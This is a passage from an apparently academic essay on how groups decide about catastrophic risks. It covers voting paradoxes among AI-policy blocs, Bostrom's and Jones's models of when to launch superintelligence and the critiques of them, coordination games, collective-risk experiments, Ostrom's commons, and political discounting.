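| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Pause | Regulated race | Unregulated race |
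| Leaders | Regulated race | Unregulated race | Pause |
| Challengers | Unregulated race | Pause | Regulated race |

The leaders want to stay ahead, so a pause is the worst outcome for them. The challengers want to catch up and fear that regulations would lock in the leaders' advantage. They would rather everyone stopped than race under rules the leaders wrote.

The cautious bloc and the challengers prefer a pause to a regulated race. The cautious bloc and the leaders prefer a regulated race to an unregulated one. But the leaders and the challengers prefer an unregulated race to a pause. So whichever policy the blocs adopt, two of the three would vote for the same alternative.

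The result depends on the order of voting. If the blocs first choose between a pause and a regulated race, the pause wins and then loses to the unregulated race. If they first choose between the two kinds of race, the regulated race wins and then loses to the pause. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome without changing any bloc's preferences.

Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out his conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

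- Unrestricted domain: it works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences the group must always follow.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure can meet all four conditions and always give a ranking without cycles. Because Arrow's theorem concerns preferences rather than the yes-or-no judgements of the discursive dilemma, it raises doubt about whether humanity has a common interest, as well as about humanity's ability to act.

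The cycle disappears if preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line, such as from most to least cautious, so that each bloc likes an option less the further it lies from that bloc's favourite. If the challengers came to prefer a regulated race to a pause, the regulated race would beat both alternatives. No arrangement makes the blocs' current preferences single-peaked, as *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) suggests readers verify. With three options, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but each of these policies is some bloc's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

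Another way out is to drop the independence condition, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* describes as controversial. The Borda count does this by giving two points for a first choice and one for a second. The three policies tie if the blocs are equal in size, but suppose the cautious bloc has 40 per cent of the world's people, the leaders 35 per cent and the challengers 25 per cent. For every hundred people, the regulated race gets 110 points, the pause 105 and the unregulated race 85, so the regulated race wins. Without the unregulated race on the list, the pause would beat the regulated race 65 to 35, so including an option that finishes last changes the winner.

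Arrow's theorem does not affect unanimous preferences. If all three blocs rank extinction below every other outcome, any procedure that satisfies weak Pareto will also rank it last. But the blocs are choosing between policies that combine different chances of extinction with different benefits. Rankings also leave out how much each bloc would gain or lose. If we could measure those gains and losses on a common scale, we could add them up and avoid the theorem, but people would have to agree on the scale.

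### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people who already exist, as measured in years of life. In 2003 he had argued that when future generations count, even very long delays to new technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Counting only the living leads him to favour much shorter delays, because about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

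His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Let L₀ be average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L₁ life expectancy if the launch succeeds, and p the probability that it kills everyone. Launching gives people an average of (1 − p) × L₁ more years, so it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years. For L₁ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. It is this high almost entirely because of the assumption about longevity. If a successful launch added only 20 years, L₁ would be 60 and the break-even risk would be about 33 per cent.

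His next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40 and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. In effect, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work improves their chances by more than the ordinary risk of dying that year reduces them. Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

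| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is often short when safety improves very slowly, because delay achieves little, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. The danger remaining at the best time to launch can still be large. In the middle column, it is a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

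Further refinements change the timing. If people value later years less than earlier ones, they should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life then count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better than it is now, the same preference can favour an earlier launch. Bostrom also considers that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and this caution lengthens the wait. In a more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can finally study the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can also test the system, the deployment date should depend on the results.

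Even on this single scale, people's interests conflict. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who can expect to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, and someone with ten years left about four months.

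Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations and any extra benefits to the country or people who launch first. It also treats the launch date as if one decision-maker could set it, although nobody has that control. A badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

### What the calculation leaves out

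Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, considers Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people now alive, and that it mostly measures their well-being and ignores what else they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. This seriously weakens the comparison with surgery, because patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas a company or government that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone.

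Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed that he can disown when challenged by saying he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state the limits of his argument, and his subtitle refers to "existing people". But his line about surgery comes without that qualification, and policymakers may remember it better than the disclaimers.

Another critic, arguing with Bostrom online, objected that existing people do care whether humanity continues. The critic suggested that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Under the paper's welfare-based, person-affecting view, that future need not be bad, so the choice of view largely determines the conclusion. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated position and is worth studying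 separately. He added that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit current citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible people. That may be true, but a government that spends little on the distant future may still care whether humanity has one.

Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the mass killing monstrous, yet it would leave about 240 million survivors who could have children, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a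 random group of people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the killing would make people's lives extremely unequal. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they do not explain why the loss of all later generations should not count.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had studied a similar gamble with money as well as years of life. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. Society can choose when to stop using it. Another year is worthwhile as long as 1 per cent of the value of a year of life is less than 10 per cent of a year's consumption, so society should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times annual consumption. For the average American, a year of life is now worth roughly $250,000, about six times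 annual consumption of roughly $40,000.

How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level.

- If γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c times annual consumption. It reaches ten when c is about 55, after 40 years of growth. The total risk of extinction is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
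- If γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1 times annual consumption. It reaches ten when c is 1.57, after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

If the AI carried a 2 per cent risk each year, people would have to stop when the ratio reached five. The ratio is already six, so in both cases they should never start.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a permanent rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent. He then repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

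| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | Largest acceptable risk for faster growth | Largest acceptable risk if people also live twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, because the well-being people get from consumption has an upper limit. The limit does not apply to longer life, which helps explain why Bostrom's figures are so high. Jones also notes that people with little to spend gain more from each extra dollar, so they should be more willing than the rich to accept the risk.

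Caring more about the future does not settle the matter either, because it can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give more weight to later generations, since there is more to lose. If AI also lengthens life, those generations benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. Like Bostrom's simplest model, Jones's calculations treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds this to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and his corrected calculations, published in August 2025, favour a pause under some assumptions.

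### Whose values?

Someone has to choose γ, the weight given to future people, and the value of a longer life. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that existential risk researchers have made such choices on behalf of humanity while holding values that few people share. Cremer and Kemp worked in the field themselves, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, when they published the first version in 2021.

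Cremer and Kemp describe the field's dominant outlook as a combination of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. The field also depends heavily on very rich donors. These facts undermine the assumption that the rest of humanity shares the field's values, though, as Cremer and Kemp accept, they don't show that those values are wrong.

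Bostrom's early definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, yet many people would consider such a future a great success. Similarly, someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology may see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see faster progress as the danger.

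Given such disagreements, Ord proposes making humanity safe first and deciding on its future later, in a long period of collective reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what that potential is. Even deciding which societies count as permanent dystopias requires judging what makes a society good. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and to let a much wider range of people decide which risks to take.

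Defenders of the field can reply that the case for reducing extinction risk does not depend on the field's more unusual values. Shulman and Thornley base their case on the interests of people now alive, and Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, regardless of how many people might have lived later. Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They think most people would want to avoid extinction and many moral theories give reasons to prevent it, but they see no comparable support for longtermist views about the deep future. This reply therefore works for extinction, but it does much less to justify treating technological stagnation as a catastrophe.

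People share an interest in humanity's survival, but it gives limited guidance. The guidance is clearest for dangers that bring no benefits, such as an asteroid heading for Earth. Almost everyone would want to deflect it, and they would argue mainly about who should pay. Superintelligence, however, might bring longer lives and great wealth along with the danger. A dying patient, a healthy student and a total utilitarian could all want humanity to survive and still disagree about whether to accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction for those benefits.

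## Why can people who all want to avoid a catastrophe fail to prevent it?

People create some of the danger they face because they disagree about which gambles to accept, but a group can also bring about a disaster that every member wants to avoid. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes several ways this happens. They can look alike from outside, but a remedy for one may be useless for another.

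### Three games

Imagine two rival states, A and B, that could each build a weapon capable of ending civilisation. Both would rather neither had it than both did. In the table, higher numbers are better and A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 points by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to hold back doesn't help, even if A fully believes it, because A would still get more by building. A 2-point penalty for building would help, because building would then bring 2 or −1 instead of 4 or 1, and each state would do better by holding back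 whatever it expected the other to do.

If neither state wants an advantage, and each would build only because it feared facing an armed rival, the 3s and 4s swap places.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. In this game, a state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but to build if it expects its rival to build, so two peaceful states can still arm against each other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Assurance is therefore enough, and inspections or a visible first step could end the race without any penalty. But A may not know which game B is playing, and if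 A trusts a rival that wants an advantage, A gets 0.

A group can prevent other dangers only if it reaches a target. Economists call this kind of protection a threshold public good. Suppose five states face a disaster that would cost each of them 10, and they can prevent it if at least three of them pay 2 each.

| How many of the other four pay | Result for a state that pays | Result for a state that does not |
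|---|---|---|
| None or one | −12 | −10 |
| Two | −2 | −10 |
| Three or four | −2 | 0 |

Suppose five states face a catastrophe that they can prevent only if at least three of them pay. Each state wants to pay only if exactly two others do. If fewer pay, its money is wasted, and if more pay, its money isn't needed. The five therefore need to agree on who pays. Once three have committed, each knows that the effort would fail without it, so nobody has to police them. The other two are protected without paying, and the three may resent this enough to refuse. If prevention needed all five states, none could free-ride, and they would be playing a stag hunt.

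### Whose effort counts?

No country would pay alone for the disease-detection network described earlier, because none received enough of the benefit to cover the cost. A country with a large enough share of the benefit would. For example, a measure against engineered pandemics might cost $1 trillion and save the world $10 trillion. If 20 states shared the benefit equally, each would gain only $0.5 trillion. Three of them could split the cost and still gain, but each would rather be among the 17 that pay nothing. If one state received a quarter of the benefit, it would gain $2.5 trillion, more than enough to justify paying the full cost itself. This is one reason the economist Mancur Olson expected small groups to look after their common interests better than large ones.

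Even the large state would spend too little. It would receive only a quarter of the savings from any measure, so it would fund only those that saved the world at least $4 for every dollar spent. A state that received a twentieth of the savings would require at least $20. Neither state would fund a measure that saved $3 per dollar, even though the world as a whole would gain from it.

In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort determines the result. For some goods, such as a stable climate, the result depends on the total effort, so if three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the world gets 16. Each country's contribution helps a little, and each is tempted to leave the work to others.

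In disease eradication, the country with the weakest effort sets the level of protection for all, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the rest. No country can free-ride on the others, but each may doubt that the others will finish the job. If the lagging country is too poor to do more, the others protect themselves best by paying for its vaccinations.

Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission is enough and a second adds nothing. A large, rich state would probably launch that mission to protect itself, leaving the others to argue about who should pay and whether they trust that state with the technology.

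Safety from a dangerous technology often depends on the least careful group working on it, much as eradicating a disease depends on the country with the weakest health service. Even if nineteen laboratories refuse to make a deadly virus, a twentieth can still make it.

### When one mistaken actor is enough

One member of a group can harm everyone without being greedy or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all care only about the common good, but any of whom can act alone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each weighs the benefits against the harm. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth decides in favour and cools the planet.

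Suppose that the release would do more harm than good, and that each country independently has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one of N countries goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each country independently has a 5 per cent chance of taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one takes it is 23 per cent with five countries, 64 per cent with twenty and 92 per cent with fifty. The risk grows even though no individual country becomes more reckless. The group in effect acts on its most optimistic member's estimate of the action's value, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

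The curse also works in reverse when any member can block something good. If a worthwhile treaty needs all twenty countries to ratify it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 64 per cent of the time. The near-unanimity that governments mostly rely on therefore puts good proposals at risk, and it doesn't stop one government from carrying out a bad one alone.

These figures apply when countries make their mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same climate model, they would mostly be right or wrong together, and the risk would fall back towards 5 per cent.

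Assurances would not help here, because nobody doubts anyone's intentions. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, treat everyone else's restraint as a sign that they may be mistaken, or accept a majority vote. If each of the twenty countries independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the release, the chance that eleven or more do so is less than one in a billion. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

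One objection is that mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and he would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral action better when it succeeds, and that Ellsberg might have won if outsiders had also voted. But the result then depends on who votes, and they leave open whether the decision belongs to those who are able to act or to everyone who would live with the consequences.

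### Games about disaster

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested some of these ideas by paying students to play a game. They formed groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then see what the others had given. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing what they had left. The experimenters announced the risk in advance and varied it between groups.

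| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everybody pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None of 10 |

Paying to reach the target would have left players in the 10 per cent groups poorer, so missing it was not a failure to act on a common interest. The players had a strong common interest in reaching the target only at 90 per cent, and half of those groups still missed it. Many groups came close. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that this is the worst way to fail, because the players pay most of the cost and still face the loss.

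Milinski's players could communicate only through the amounts they gave. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a similar experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Messages helped cooperative players persist when the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

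Barrett worked out in theory that a climate treaty needs no enforcement if countries know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lies and staying clear of it costs little compared with crossing it. Any country that cheated would bring the disaster on itself as well as on everyone else.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in forty groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and give them to the group. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group gave, but lost €15 if the group gave fewer than 150. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

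Players in some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Players in others knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after they had contributed.

| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
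| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | None of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | None of 10 |

Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made no significant difference. Players who did not know the point at which disaster would begin contributed half as much, although they proposed and pledged more than the others.

Uncertainty about the threshold turned a game in which trust was enough into a prisoner's dilemma. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149, one more chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The buyer also gets the 5-cent payment, but an expensive chip costs €1, so a player does better not to buy it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together.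 If all of them had bought every chip, each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

Better science could in principle reverse this. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would be likely to succeed if the uncertainty was below a certain level and likely to fail if it was above it. Their players behaved much as predicted. With the prices of the 2012 game, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, for example from 143 to 157. Climate scientists cannot estimate tipping points nearly that precisely. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to be close to zero and never will be. Still, players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual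 damage, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper that reviews these experiments.

### From students to states

The experiments are good evidence about incentives. Students at one university gave twice as much when they knew where the threshold was, so a general lack of foresight or goodwill cannot explain why the other groups failed. The players who lost had also mostly understood the game. These results count against calling humanity imprudent whenever it fails to prevent a disaster.

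These experiments are much weaker evidence about how often states will fail. A student who loses €15 that an experimenter has just handed over answers to nobody, while a minister answers to voters, industries and allies, and may have left office before the loss arrives. The Magdeburg players also had identical budgets and stood to lose the same amount, so a fair share was obvious, and more than half of those in the certainty groups gave exactly that, 15 chips. States differ enormously in wealth, past responsibility and what they stand to lose. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, which tested unequal players, found that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

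Some of the differences favour states. They meet repeatedly, and they can restrict trade with a country that refuses to take part. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such restrictions as a way to give countries a reason to cooperate when fear of crossing the threshold is not enough.

Larger groups are probably more likely to fail. When the threshold was certain, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, but two players out of 200 gave far less, and each caused their group to fail. If one government in a hundred behaved like that, a plan that needed all 193 members of the United Nations to keep their word would fail about 86 per cent of the time. A plan that could survive a few defections would fail much less often, which is a reason to set targets with some slack.

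### Does competition ruin what everyone values?

Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay "Meditations on Moloch" builds a much broader theory on the prisoner's dilemma, and it has shaped how many people who worry about AI talk about coordination. Moloch is a god of child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for modern civilisation. Alexander uses it for the force that seems to push people into outcomes they all hate. He doesn't believe any such being exists, and part of his point is that imagining civilisation as an agent makes it clearer that nobody is in charge of it.

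Alexander argues that intense competition rewards whoever gives up something valuable for an advantage. A factory owner who pays better wages than competitors goes out of business, and a country that disarms invites invasion. Once everyone has made the same sacrifice, nobody is ahead, but what they gave up is gone. New technology makes this worse by giving competitors more things to sacrifice. He thinks only coordination can hold the process back for long, and he doubts that human institutions are strong enough.

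In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. When the others notice, they switch theirs off too, and every farm ends up earning nothing.

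In another example, everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply, suggests that the rule would not last. Somebody would admit over dinner that it was absurd, their family would agree, and word would spread from one trusted group to the next. That is plausible because the country is playing a stag hunt, in which nobody wants to go on with the shocks once they expect the others to stop. By contrast, a fish farmer who learns that all the others hate pollution still gains $299 by switching off the filter. Alexander's examples include both games, and calling them all Moloch obscures that some are much easier to escape than others.

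The reply also makes two stronger objections. First, some of the supposed traps are not traps. Owners of dangerous sweatshops, for example, may not care much about their workers, in which case the danger reflects what the owners want rather than a failure to coordinate. Second, people rarely play a prisoner's dilemma only once, so they can stop cooperating with someone who cheats.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an exact condition for when this threat is enough. Suppose that everyone cooperates until somebody is caught cheating, and that nobody cooperates again afterwards. Let G be what a participant gains by cheating once, v what each gains per period when all cooperate rather than all cheat, ψ the chance of catching a cheat, and δ the weight of the next period relative to this one. Cooperation can last if, for every participant,

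(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv

For the fish farms, G is $299 and v is $700. If farmers weight next month 99 per cent as heavily as this month, a half per cent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating. So the lake is easier to save than Alexander suggests, at least if the farmers really would all go back to polluting because one of them cheated.

The same formula shows why global catastrophes are harder to prevent. If a new weapon gave its owner a lasting advantage, G could be a hundred times v. A government that valued next year at 90 per cent of this year would then cheat even if it was certain to be caught. If cheating can kill everyone, there may also be no next period in which to punish the cheat.

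### One diagnosis for everything?

Dasdan also attempts a general diagnosis, in a working paper that first appeared in December 2025 and that Dasdan revised heavily in November 2026. It treats long working hours, climate change, bank runs and the race to build powerful AI as examples of one structure with five features:

- There are many independent actors.
- Each can do something that harms the others.
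- Doing it pays, whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if nobody did it.
- Nobody can easily enforce restraint.

Dasdan proves that the third and fourth features together make universal defection the only stable outcome of a single round. Computer proof-checkers have verified the proof, but Dasdan acknowledges that the result is close to the standard definition of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The revised version withdraws an earlier claim that this outcome can arise only from these two features. The claim is true if all the players are alike, but Dasdan gives a counterexample with two unequal players.

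The weakest part is Dasdan's index of severity, which is the geometric mean of five grades, each from 10 to 10,000. AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs all score 1,000. The grades are one person's judgement, and lowering three of AI's by one step each would reduce its score to 1,000. Bank runs score the same as nuclear rivalry even though deposit insurance has prevented most runs by ordinary savers. The index also rises with how much people would gain from cooperating, although by Dasdan's own formula a larger gain makes cooperation easier to sustain.

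The list of features is more useful than the score because it shows where the diagnosis could be wrong. Dasdan concedes that AI developers may be in a stag hunt, as some formal models of the race suggest, and that a developer who expects to win might prefer the race to joint restraint. Assurance that others will hold back would help in a stag hunt, but poor coordination doesn't explain the behavior of a developer who prefers to race.

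Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, consider models like these too narrow. The models usually have a few kinds of player and fixed rules, whereas people invent new ways of working together, sometimes among millions of strangers. The models also assume that everyone already knows what is at stake, but in practice somebody has to find out first. The geochemist Clair Patterson spent years documenting lead pollution and building a network of concerned people before governments acted. Yang and Sandberg would therefore put more effort into how groups gather and combine information. The Magdeburg results give them some support, since the players who failed were missing one number. But the results also show the limits of this approach, because for many dangers nobody can find out that number in time.

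### Ostrom's villages

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that people often escape these traps without a ruler to force them. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes communities that managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common alpine meadow than they could feed through the winter.

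At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. They made a list of the places and drew lots for them every September. Each boat then moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The system took almost no effort to enforce, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good place would be there to defend it.

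These cases disprove the idea that people who share a resource will always ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes control, but they don't show that communities usually succeed. Ostrom also described fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir where nobody had managed to limit the fishing.

The successful groups Ostrom studied tended to be small, with clear boundaries, easy ways to watch each other, and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders. Dasdan points out that states lack effective penalties and easy monitoring because they guard their sovereignty and have no authority above them. The number of states is less of an obstacle, since there are only about two hundred governments and a handful of them account for most of the danger from nuclear weapons. Satellites have also made it easier to watch for new missile silos or burning forests. But a state with nuclear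 weapons is much harder to penalize than a member of a village. People also can't learn from an extinction and change their rules afterward, as Ostrom's communities could after a bad season.

Ostrom recommended a polycentric approach to climate change, in which cities, regions, companies and countries all act at their own level and learn from one another, rather than waiting for a world government or even a single world treaty. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) compared this with relying on global cooperation alone, using student volunteers and a version of Milinski's game, and the results favoured the polycentric approach.

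That is encouraging for dangers that shrink a little with every contribution, especially if the contributors also benefit locally. A city that replaces its diesel buses gets cleaner air whether or not other cities do the same. But banning research on dangerous viruses makes a city hardly any safer if a laboratory on another continent continues it.

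## Why do governments and companies give so little weight to distant risks?

Before they went home, the students in these experiments found out whether they had lost their money. But governments and companies often have to pay now to prevent a loss that may come decades later, if at all, when other people will be in charge. So even a country that had solved its coordination problems might do too little, because its decision-makers care too little about the distant future.

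### Discounting, broken plans and short terms in office

If a decision-maker's discount rate is r, a loss t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of what it would count for today.

| Discount rate | Weight of a loss 10 years away | 50 years away | 100 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 91% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% a year | 74% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% a year | 39% | 0.9% | 0.007% |

At an annual discount rate of 1 per cent, it is worth paying up to £61 billion today to prevent a loss of £100 billion that is certain to occur in 50 years, but at 10 per cent it is worth paying only about £850 million.

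Some discounting is reasonable. Money invested at 4 per cent a year grows sevenfold in 50 years, so a government might do better to invest the money a sea wall would cost and use the proceeds to compensate flood victims later. That reasoning fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

A high discount rate differs from time inconsistency, which means making a plan and then abandoning it when it comes due. Suppose a government gives costs and savings after the current year half weight. Next year it could spend £10 billion on flood defences that would save £15 billion the year after. Today it counts these as a cost of £5 billion and a saving of £7.5 billion, so it announces the plan. A year later the cost counts as the full £10 billion and the saving still counts as £7.5 billion, so the government postpones the work. If it reasons this way every year, it will keep planning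 to build the defences the following year and never build them.

A government with a constant discount rate of 60 per cent wouldn't build the defences either, but it would never have planned to. It would value the saving at £9.4 billion when the bill arrived, so it would consider the project a bad bargain both today and next year. Only the inconsistent government would vote today for a law that forced it to build.

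Something like time inconsistency may have delayed New Orleans's flood defences. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, recount that the federal government expanded its work on the defences after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. It moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The government's commitment to finishing seems to have weakened as memories of Betsy faded, although large projects run late for many reasons.

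Short tenure can produce the same neglect in someone who doesn't discount at all. Suppose a minister has a one-in-four chance of leaving office each year and considers only what happens during her tenure. She has about a 6 per cent chance of still being in office in ten years, so she gives a loss ten years away the same weight as someone with an annual discount rate of 33 per cent. A longer term would make her more careful, but it wouldn't make impatient voters more patient.

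In Cargill and John's essay collection *The Long View* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill name uncertainty and bias as causes of political short-termism, in addition to time inconsistency and electoral incentives.

### Voters and flood defences

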